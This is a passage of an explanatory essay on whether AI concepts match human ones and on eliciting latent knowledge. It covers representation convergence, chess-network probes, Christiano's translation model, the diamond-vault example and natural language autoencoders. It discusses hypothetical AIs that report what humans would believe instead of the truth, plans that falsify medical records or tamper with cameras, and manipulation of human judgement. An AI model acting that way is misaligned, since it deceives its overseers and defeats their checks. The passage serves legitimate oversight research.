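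*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) doubted that even the neighbour lists showed much. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. When the researchers expanded the collection to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model might now find a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match. The models' broad categories matched, but the models organised the details within them differently.

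*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that agreement fell at least partly because finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million items is a harder test. That probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data kept their agreement in the larger collection.

The argument about overall structure is also unsettled. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total link length. More capable models shared more of these links, which suggests agreement well beyond small neighbourhoods. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeats the older one. They also found that the correction for lucky layers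 can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers, similarity still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider convergence in overall structure an open question.

All these studies are compatible with machines and humans agreeing on broad categories but disagreeing on detail, which could be bad for an operator. Diethylene glycol, the solvent that killed the people who took the 1937 elixir, is chemically close to propylene glycol, which drug makers use safely. Two systems could classify both as "syrupy solvents" and still disagree about which one is safe to drink.

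### Comparing models with people

Agreement among models is only indirect evidence that their concepts resemble human ones, because models could become more like each other and less like us. Direct comparisons with people show some resemblance. Huh and colleagues cite studies that matched activity in neural networks with activity in brains. They also reproduced a finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as human vision does. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether the factors thought to make models converge, such as size and training on several kinds of data, also make them more like brains.

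There are two reasons to be cautious about the resemblance between machine and human representations. First, similar patterns may not have similar meanings. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that alignment scores don't establish what a representation is about, and that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations. Second, the resemblance may reflect how people build AI. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like systems, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Language models also learn human categories from text that people wrote. An AI that learned chemistry from millions of its own experiments would be less likely to use those categories.

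### Human concepts inside a chess network

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with 270 million parameters. It plays chess at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations, which makes it a cleaner case than AlphaGo, which got some of its strength from search.

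The researchers looked for six human chess concepts in the network's activations: knight outposts (knights deep in enemy territory, each protected by a pawn), control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, open files and diagonals, pawn advances on the king's side, and pawn advances on the queen's side. For each concept, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict from the activations whether a position contains the concept, at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18.

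On ordinary chess positions, the best probes reached accuracies of up to about 85% in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Lomasov and colleagues concluded that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations", even though those layers are closest to the network's choice of move.

They also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings don't help. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. For knight outposts, the best probe's score fell from 84% to 72%. The paper puts the overall drop at 10–20%, but the drops in its results table range from about 1 to 12 percentage points. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the network memorises patterns without understanding the concepts.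 But the network plays Chess960 at close to amateur level, so the result is better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar positions than of how it works when it plays well.

### Absent or unreadable?

The fall in the deeper layers has at least three possible explanations. The network may have replaced the human concepts with others, as Lomasov and colleagues interpret it. It may still represent the human concepts in a form the probes can't detect. Or it may have used them early on and then discarded them, as someone adding up a bill can forget the individual prices once they have the total.

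The probes can't settle which is right. Two of the three types check whether a weighted sum of the activations at a single token (one item in the sequence the network processes) indicates the concept. They would miss a concept that the network had spread over several tokens or stored in a more complicated way. The third type passes all 79 tokens through a small neural network, so it should have caught some of these cases. But on ordinary positions it recognised knight outposts only 62% of the time, compared with 84% for the best of the simpler probes. Because it did worse even with access to all the information the simpler probes used, its failures in the deeper layers are weak evidence that the concepts are gone.

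A more powerful probe could instead find a concept that the network never uses. The positions of the pieces determine whether there is a knight outpost, so a strong enough probe could recover the board from the activations and compute the answer from that. This is also a worry for the early layers, which are close to the raw description of the board. A better test would change the part of the activations that seems to represent an outpost and check whether the network's choice of move changes as it should.

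Operators would need to respond differently depending on which explanation is right. If a concept is present but hard to read, better tools could reveal it. If the network has discarded it after use, operators could look for it in earlier layers. They would have to learn something new only if the network has replaced the concept. The study can't show how many new concepts the network has, because it tested only for six that people already knew.

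### Will scale close the gap?

Hewitt and colleagues argue against a view they call automatic convergence. Its supporters accept that people and machines understand the world differently today, but expect the difference to disappear as models grow. A few years ago, models could barely write a coherent paragraph, and they now write poetry and code, which supporters take as a sign that the overlap between human and machine concepts has been growing.

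Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may only have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human ability. Machines that surpass people, as AlphaGo and the protein-structure system AlphaFold have done, are likely to diverge from human concepts again, because people don't yet know how to do what these systems do. Hewitt and colleagues also expect that machines will always respond to some inputs in ways people can't make sense of. For example, changing one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's answer.

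The point about superhuman ability matters more for vetting plans, but it doesn't prove that the machine has new concepts. A system can beat people by calculating more with familiar ideas, as early chess engines did. The odd responses to prompts may also be defects that later systems won't have. But the reply does show that the trend so far is poor evidence about the future. Models that learn to write like people will pick up human concepts along the way, but they may learn different ones once there are no more human examples to copy.

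### Concepts people haven't reached yet

Both sides could be right, because convergence is a claim about the concepts that capable minds end up with, and people may not have reached them yet. In Chan, Lang and Jenner's account of Wentworth's views, the hypothesis is that humans use natural abstractions, but not all of them. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn it quickly once they see some. People should likewise be able to learn a natural abstraction that an AI found first, unless it is too complex for a human brain. Grandmasters have learned some of the concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero.

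People may be slow to learn concepts that nobody can point at. Temperature is a textbook natural latent, and everyone has felt hot and cold. Even so, natural philosophers did not clearly separate temperature from heat until the eighteenth century. A person from before then had the same kind of brain as a modern physicist and lived in the same world, but could not have judged a plan that depended on the difference.

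If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, operators should therefore worry less that an AI's concepts differ from their own, but about as much as before that it has concepts they lack. They could expect its concept of a tree or a pump to be close to theirs, but its plan might still depend on something no scientist has thought of. It is less clear whether its concepts of "harmless" or "acceptable" would also be close to theirs. Chan, Lang and Jenner treat it as an especially fortunate possibility that human values are natural abstractions. If they aren't, an AI could share all of our physics and biology and still have no concept that matches what its operators mean by harm.

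## What is lost when a plan is translated into human terms

Suppose an AI is completely honest and shares the human concept behind every word people already use. Its operators still can't read its model of the world, so it has to translate. It must either leave out anything in the model that has no human counterpart or put it into a category people already have.

In 2021 Christiano described a simple formal model of this situation and found two ways the translation could go wrong. The AI might translate correctly and still leave out something the operators needed to know. Or training might produce an AI that doesn't translate at all, but does something else that gives the same answers whenever people can check them.

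### Two models of one world

The human model has four parts. S is the set of possible states of the world, each of which is a whole history of events, such as which objects exist and how they move over time. P gives the probability of each state. For example, cars are usually on roads, and objects usually obey Newton's laws. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O specifies what a person would observe in each state.

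The AI's model has states S′, probabilities P′ and an observation rule O′. It shares only the observations, Ω, with the human model. The AI might track many small parts that move separately where people think of solid objects, and it might classify plants without a category for "tree".

The translation c assigns a state in S to each state in S′. To answer a question q honestly after observing ω, the AI works out how probable each of its own states is, applies c, and reads off the answer from the human states that result:

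IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here "Answer" stands for the ordinary meaning of the question in the human model.

The translation loses information because it can assign the same human state to many different AI states. Suppose the AI keeps track of bacteria and its operators have never heard of them. Two histories that differ only in where the bacteria live will then translate into the same human history. The operators can learn that someone is sick, but sickness seems to them to come and go unpredictably, and the translation gives them no reason to think otherwise.

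Christiano's more worrying example replaces the bacteria with tiny machines that the AI's plan would build. In the translated version of events, people seem to be in control. In the AI's own model, the machines could easily overpower them, and computers made of such machines are already steering the future. If an operator asks whether people are in control, the AI may answer yes without lying, because that answer is correct for the translated version, which leaves out the machines.

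### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI proposes to treat Alice with tiny machines, and its operators have no concept of them. They ask whether she will be well a month after the treatment. The AI's model has five possible states at that point, and for simplicity, nobody who is sick after a month recovers within the year.

| State after one month | Probability | Faithful translation | Medical records | Alice after a year |
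|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well, no machines | 0.50 | Well | Well | Well |
| Well, inert machines | 0.28 | Well | Well | Well |
| Well, machines that later do harm | 0.15 | Well | Well | Harmed |
| Sick | 0.05 | Sick | Sick | Sick |
| Sick, but records show well | 0.02 | Sick | Well | Sick |

The translation merges the first three states, so an accurate report gives Alice a 0.50 + 0.28 + 0.15 = 93% chance of being well. But among the cases that count as "well", the chance of later harm is 0.15/0.93, or about 16%. The operators can't see this risk because their model has only one state where the AI's has three.

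They can recover it without learning anything about the machines by asking whether Alice will be well after a year. Cases with harmful machines then no longer count as "well", and the answer falls to 0.50 + 0.28 = 78%.

The question they ask could decide which plan they approve. Suppose an ordinary drug has a 90% chance of curing Alice permanently and would otherwise leave her sick. The machines score higher than the drug on the first question, 93% to 90%, but lower on the second, 78% to 90%. The problem gets worse if the AI searches through thousands of plans for the one with the best score after a month. Plans whose harm starts in the second month will do well in that search, even if nobody designed them to deceive.

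The AI could also warn the operators that "well" in the translation covers several cases that will turn out differently, even if it can't explain how they differ. Christiano thought this might be better than forcing every case into a human category, but he didn't think safety required it.

### Consequences that people understand

Christiano at first expected the lost information to be a severe problem. After more thought, he tentatively concluded that it probably isn't, as long as nothing else goes wrong first. He reasoned that an event people can't understand harms them only if it has consequences they do understand. Operators can therefore ask whether machines affect people's health, freedom or anything else they care about, and don't need to hear about machines that have no such effects.

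A later discussion of the problem gives the hypothetical example of an operation that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would pass every test of health, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules might ask whether the dog would be healthy after surgery and be told that it would. The answer would be no if they asked whether it would still be alive in six months.

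The objection about delayed harm is the easiest to answer, but only when somebody intends the harm. Asking about next year would miss a disaster in thirty years, and the AI may not have made detailed predictions that far ahead. Christiano replied that if an AI is causing trouble with its machines, or can prevent it, it must be doing some abstract reasoning about their long-term effects. People would need access to that reasoning, but they could get it without having a word for the machines. Even if computers built from the machines did the detailed planning, the AI would need some reason to expect those plans to turn out a certain way.

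This reply doesn't cover accidents. An AI could know as little about the side effects of a new mechanism as refrigerator engineers once knew about what their coolants did to the ozone layer. Even a perfect translation of everything the AI knew would then leave out the danger.

Harm to people's own deliberation is harder to deal with, because it changes the judgement they would use to notice it. Suppose the machines slightly bias the firing of people's neurons so that those people eventually choose to make as many paperclips as possible. A year later, they may be delighted with how things have gone. Christiano answered that the operators only need to learn that events they had regarded as random systematically favour paperclips, which they can understand without knowing how the machines work.

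Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips and picks a ten-second advert to bring that about. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful, and nothing that happened in between looks like manipulation. Christiano and colleagues did not expect their methods to reveal what the advert had done. They suggested comparing many possible futures that look equally good to the viewer today, including futures with different adverts. In almost all of them the viewer thinks a life of making paperclips is a bad idea, so the one future in which the viewer thinks otherwise should carry little weight.

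Christiano and colleagues also described a case in which this comparison of futures would mislead. If people slowly went mad in every atmosphere except the usual one, most of the futures being compared might contain mad people, and sanity would look like the exception. The AI would therefore need some idea of which conditions human minds are adapted to. They called the proposal their best current guess and said it would take much more work to find out whether it was viable. By their own account, the reply about consequences is incomplete here, because asking people what they think of the result doesn't help if the plan has changed how they think.

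Some harms have no name yet. Dutch sailors landed on Mauritius in 1598, and the dodo disappeared within about a century. Naturalists did not generally accept that species could die out until Georges Cuvier's work in the 1790s. Sailors could have understood the question "will there be any dodos in a hundred years?", so the harm had a consequence that could be put in human terms. But they had little reason to ask, and the dodo was already gone by the time people had the concept of extinction.

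Christiano argues that people don't yet need to recognise every harm they lack words for. They need an AI that keeps them safe, preserves their options and lets them go on learning, so that they can decide what to do about those harms once they have better concepts. This only helps if the harm can still be prevented or reversed by then, and the dodo was extinct before people understood that species could die out.

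### Why mundane questions might be enough

Christiano and colleagues developed this answer into an argument for what they call narrow elicitation. This means asking an AI only questions that already mean something to people, and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. An operator could ask whether Alice is alive, or whether the person on camera is the same person who was there yesterday, but wouldn't ask the AI to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases. Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that honest answers to narrow questions would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

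In their rough scheme, a person uses these answers to judge only what happens to them over the next 24 hours. They choose the person they would most trust with the next decision from the possible future people the AI is considering, often themselves a day later. That person chooses another in the same way. After many steps, the person chosen may have learned enough to judge long-term results that nobody today could evaluate. Small errors could accumulate, but Christiano and colleagues pointed out that people already take this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will become.

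The most important questions are about why things look normal. Alice may look healthy on camera because she is healthy, or because the camera is showing a recording, an actor has taken her place, or tiny computers now control some of her neurons. In every case but the first, somebody has had to work to make her look healthy. The AI has to distinguish the normal explanation from the others, but it doesn't have to explain how the others work. An operator would have enough reason to reject the plan if the AI said only, "This happened for reasons you wouldn't understand."

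Christiano and colleagues used two questions to Bob to show where the boundary lies between an acceptable explanation and a false one. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Even if tiny machines had nudged one of his neurons, Christiano and colleagues would still accept "it was random" as an explanation, because people had no better explanation for the 7. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. People can explain this answer by saying that he knows it and is inclined to give it. If a machine had hollowed out the relevant part of his brain and were now producing his answers, it would be plainly false to say he answered from what he learned at school.

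Narrow elicitation can therefore leave much of a plan undisclosed. In the worked example, the operators could learn that Alice has a 78% chance of being well after a year and never hear that the machines exist. Christiano and colleagues accepted this even for neurons full of machines that could influence the neurons' firing but weren't yet doing much. Their argument depends on people staying safe and being able to change course as they learn, so it is more persuasive for a treatment that doctors can stop than for machines that nobody can recall.

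This part of the plan has had little attention since. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is a researcher's 2026 account of work at the organisation, which also published the 2021 report. It still favours an AI that keeps its user safe and defers hard questions to the user's future self, and it calls the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of the organisation's agenda.

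### The diamond in the vault

All of this assumes that the AI applies c. The other danger is that developers try to train a system to translate and it learns to do something else. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts that people can't observe.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many moving parts, which the AI can operate in complicated ways to stop thieves. One component of the AI, the predictor, takes some footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and say whether it looks good. The AI then searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage.

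Some of these action sequences are far too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The footage would look perfect, but to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the real one is gone, the predictor must somehow represent the trick. The operators would like to find out from the predictor whether the diamond is really there.

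The natural approach is to add a question-answering component, called the reporter, which can use the predictor's internal calculations. Developers would train it on simple situations in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it goes on answering honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training might produce:

- The direct translator works out what is happening according to the predictor and puts it in human terms, so it applies c.
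- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and the actions, and reports that.

Christiano's formal model describes the human simulator as a detour through the observations. It starts from a state in the AI's model, finds what people would observe in that state, and then finds the human states that would best explain the observation:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

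c and c* give much the same answers when the observations are accurate and informative, but their answers differ when something has corrupted the observations in a way people can't detect. The table below shows how each reporter would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| What happened | What people see | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
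|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief took it and covered the camera clumsily | A diamond on an obvious screen | No | No | Yes |
| A thief took it and tampered undetectably | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

The training data can include only the first three situations. Both reporters answer those perfectly, so training does not favor the translator. Adding the fourth situation would make things worse, because the people labelling it would mistakenly say the diamond was there, and training would reward the simulator for agreeing. Any other labelling mistake would also favor the simulator, because it imitates people and so reproduces their mistakes.

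### What the simulator would say about Alice

In the example of Alice, a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from her medical records. If that person trusts the records, the simulator puts her chance of being well after a month at 0.50 + 0.28 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 95%. That is only two percentage points higher than the faithful answer, but the whole difference comes from cases where the records are false.

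Asking about later consequences, which worked well with a faithful translator, is much less reliable with a simulator. If the harm the machines do shows up in Alice's records, the simulator will predict an 80% chance that she is well after a year, close to the true 78%. If the machines also falsify her records, it will still predict 95%.

A search for high-scoring plans would make this small error much larger. If a plan were certain to leave Alice sick and falsify her records, the direct translator would give her a 0% chance of being well, while the human simulator would give her 100%. An AI searching for plans the simulator rated highly would therefore have an incentive to find plans that falsify records.

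### Which reporter would training find?

When two solutions fit the data equally well, training often finds the simpler one, so it matters which reporter is simpler. The translator seems simpler at first, because it needs something like a dictionary between the two models, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the world.

But the dictionary may have to grow as the AI becomes more capable, while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, a rule for counting the people in a room might be fairly short. The rule would have to be longer if the predictor represented molecules, and longer still for atoms or fields. At some point, simulating a person may be simpler than translating. Christiano was not very confident in this argument, and he and his colleagues acknowledged that their physics example was unrealistic, but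 they thought translation might already be quite complex for existing neural networks, whose workings are complicated and mostly unfamiliar.

Christiano and colleagues called the part of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that deals with translating between an AI's concepts and human ones "ontology identification". In this special case, the AI's knowledge is a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They were unsure whether this made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved. They worried less about tidy mismatches, such as an AI that thinks in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects, than about messy ones in which people might not recognise the AI's categories as abstractions at all.

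Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents offers some hope, because it gives conditions under which the AI's model must contain the information needed for a translation. But it doesn't establish which reporter will result from training. The vault's predictor may contain enough information to locate the diamond, and the reporter may still base its answers on the footage instead.

### Two remedies and their counterexamples

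Christiano and colleagues tested remedies with a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable situation in which the training would produce a bad reporter. A single plausible failure defeats the proposal, because the researchers wanted a method that would work however capable the AI became and however it worked internally.

One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the people watching. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool these observers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator uses number 9, while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nobody has tampered with anything. Because the operator supplies the label, the correct answer is "tampered", which the direct translator gives and a reporter that imitates the observers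 does not.

The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter fits the new data as well as the translator does. It fails only on the plans for which operators most need an honest reporter, those that exploit something no human has thought of, such as an undiscovered fact about transistors that lets the AI corrupt the camera's memory.

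The builder can try again by having AI assistants teach the operator new science, so that the labels reflect a better understanding. The breaker can then propose a reporter that imitates the best-informed human the assistants could produce. The builder's strategy still fails if the AI can gain knowledge through ordinary training with fewer resources than people need to gain it through science. Christiano and colleagues thought this was plausible. For example, a future system that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

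The other remedy is for developers to penalise a reporter when its answers change abruptly between similar situations. Sam Marks won a prize for proposing this in a contest described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022). Suppose a thief attempts a series of robberies, putting up a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth the thief does it between two frames. Very little has changed in the vault between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

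To apply the penalty, developers need a way to tell when two situations are similar. The obvious method, comparing the predictor's activations, could fail because the predictor might store its knowledge as something like a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the list but describes a very different world. A faithful translator would then have to change its answers abruptly, so the penalty might favour the simulator. The contest's organisers hadn't found a definition of continuity that avoided this problem.

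These counterexamples show that neither remedy is guaranteed to work. Nobody knows whether real AI systems resemble the ones the breaker imagined, so either remedy might still work in practice. A remedy that usually works could be useful to an operator deciding whether to trust a particular reporter, provided there was some way to find out when it had failed.

### Where the problem stands

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy can be certain of producing an honest agent if it uses only feedback on the agent's behaviour, even when all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check what it says about those measurements, but nobody measured the sunshine, so they can't directly reward a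 true answer about it. An agent that gives its own best guess about the sunshine may then score as well as one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would accept.

The theorem rules out certainty of success, but training could still produce honest agents most of the time. The result also doesn't apply to strategies that also select for something inside the agent. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out which way systems tend to generalise.

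An early set of experiments, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), imitated the vault with a trusted set of examples that had no tampering and a larger untrusted set that had some. The researchers left tampering out of the trusted set because, in the situation they cared about, people might be unable to identify it reliably.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested two families of methods on Llama 3.1 language models. One family trains on easy questions in the hope of getting honest answers to hard ones. In one case, the researchers trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and used it to judge solutions to maths problems. The other uses no labels and looks for patterns in the model that behave like truth, such as giving opposite verdicts on contradictory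 statements.

Both families had done well on standard tests, so Canavan and colleagues made the tests more realistic. In one, they added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two proposed solutions to a maths problem, regardless of which was correct. In another, they used political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning, and most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. No method reliably did well on any of the challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. This matters for ELK because "what a person would believe" could easily be more prominent in a model than "what is true".

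*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a task at which language models are much better than people, predicting the gender of a blog's author. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time, and prompting a model with human labels did not bring out its full ability. This suggests that people's labels can hold back a model that is better at the task than they are, which is a reason to look for methods that don't need them. But when the researchers counted a poem as good only if it mentioned the sun, their label-free method did no better than guessing. The method relied on the model's existing concept of a good poem and had no information about the researchers' different one. It could fail in the same way for an operator with an unusual definition of harm.

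Correct training labels can also cause problems. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained a model to admit when an answer it had just given was false, and the honesty carried over to new situations. They then repeated the training with difficult questions that the model always got wrong, usually by giving the same wrong answer. Most of the wider honesty disappeared when the labels were correct but contradicted what the model apparently believed, and much of it returned when the labels matched the model's mistaken belief. So when teaching a system to report its beliefs, it may be more important for the labels to match those beliefs than the facts. That will be hard to arrange on subjects where operators don't know what the AI believes.

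*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested telling a model how reliable its evaluator was. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Training partly rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers, and a label indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers used a label the model had never seen, for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. With this label, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. The method worked well in six of the nine runs and failed in the other three.

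The result is encouraging, but people can fully check one-digit addition. If the subject were an undiscovered mechanism, a model told to satisfy a perfect evaluator might report what it has learned, or it might only imitate a very careful human, like the reporter that checks all hundred vulnerabilities and misses the one nobody has thought of.

Other researchers try to extract a model's knowledge from its internals, for instance by training systems to describe its activations in English. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead outlines an approach based on explaining the model's predictions. The aim is still to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. Developers would first find out why the model normally predicts that a diamond will be visible, which is that the diamond is there. They would then flag any case in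 which it makes that prediction for a different reason.

A former researcher at the organisation has objected that harmless novelty would also set off the alarm. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI saves the diamond by building its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. The objection is especially serious for vetting plans, because any plan that succeeds through an undiscovered mechanism succeeds for an unusual reason. Operators would learn that the plan is unfamiliar, which they probably already knew, but not whether it is safe.

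By 2026 this approach was mostly on hold. According to the Alignment Research Center's account from that year, nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The organisation was working on the earlier step of explaining why neural networks behave as they do, well enough to predict their behaviour without running them on samples.

Christiano came back to lead that work in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he described it as resting on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thought very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network to produce it, which he thought less than 50% likely. He gave the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

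## Machine-written descriptions of a model's internal states

The operators of the vault would learn a lot if they could read the predictor's internal state in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a way to attempt this. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's activations in words. They tested the descriptions by measuring how much of each activation another copy could rebuild from the words alone.

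People sometimes check a translator in the same way. Someone who sends a letter in a language they can't read can ask a second translator, who hasn't seen the original, to translate it back. If the result is close to what they wrote, the foreign version must have kept most of the content. Checking descriptions of activations this way doesn't require anyone to label them true or false, so it avoids the labelling mistakes that can favour a human simulator.

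### From activation to English and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both adapted from copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, which is inserted where a word would normally go. It produces four or five short passages of English. The reconstructor receives only these passages and outputs a list of numbers that should match the original activation.

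Call the activation h, the description z and the reconstructor's output AR(z). Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The average covers activations from a large collection of text. The reconstructor learns by adjusting its output towards the correct numbers. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write the kinds of description that lead to small reconstruction errors.

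Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

An FVE of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means that it recovers every activation perfectly.

At first the verbalizer produced nonsense, because language models don't normally receive activations in place of words. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Before the main training, they trained the verbalizer to turn activations into these summaries and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

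### What the missing share means

With an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average. Measured as a distance, the error is √0.3, or about 55%, of that baseline. So even a fairly high score leaves the reconstruction some distance from the original.

The missing 30% may have causes other than a lack of human words for the model's concepts. The descriptions are less than 500 tokens long, so they have to leave things out. The FVE was also still rising slowly with further training, and the reconstructor may not use all the information in a description. But operators can't assume that the missing part is unimportant, because the FVE measures how much a piece of information changes the activation, and a small change can matter a great deal.

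Suppose a thief has taken the diamond, the camera still shows it, and the predictor's activation encodes the theft. A description that repeats only what a person would conclude from the footage omits the theft and makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbalizer has some incentive to mention the theft. But if the theft accounts for only 1% of the variance, omitting it lowers the FVE by about 0.01 at most, and the verbalizer may gain more by using those words for something else.

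The share the reconstructor does recover is also hard to interpret. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the model's input text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64. They used a different language model, so the comparison with Anthropic's figures is rough. Still, it seems a description could get a respectable score just by quoting the text, without revealing anything about how the model processed it.

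### Why the descriptions are readable

The formula for L does not require z to be readable or true. A string of nonsense would get a perfect score if the reconstructor could decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point this out, and they saw it begin to happen in early experiments without the warm start, when some of the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

The warm start helps because the verbalizer begins with ordinary English summaries, and a penalty then discourages it from drifting too far from that way of writing. To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor must have relied mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

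These measures keep the text readable, but they also influence what it describes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries without access to the activations. It guessed from the text what a language model would be thinking, so the verbalizer starts out describing the kinds of things Claude guessed.

### The rabbit and the mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a description was related to what the model did next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

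The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They gave both versions to the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the scale was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

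The push may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse", though another experiment partly addresses this concern. The researchers asked the model for an odd number but included a rule that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit didn't mention them. The effect was fragile, however. Small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the experiment didn't seem to work on the public version of the model.

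The descriptions also contained invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer's description included a source that did not appear in the passage. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and checking anything important by other methods.

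That advice is sensible for someone looking for leads but less helpful for someone approving a plan, because a description such as "the model is choosing a syrupy solvent" gets the theme right whether the solvent is safe or poisonous.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that machine-written descriptions have a more basic problem than invented details. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

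They give the example of a description that says a state becomes active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. Someone could then delete the second claim, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only as far as the edit changed the reconstruction, whether or not the new wording was true.

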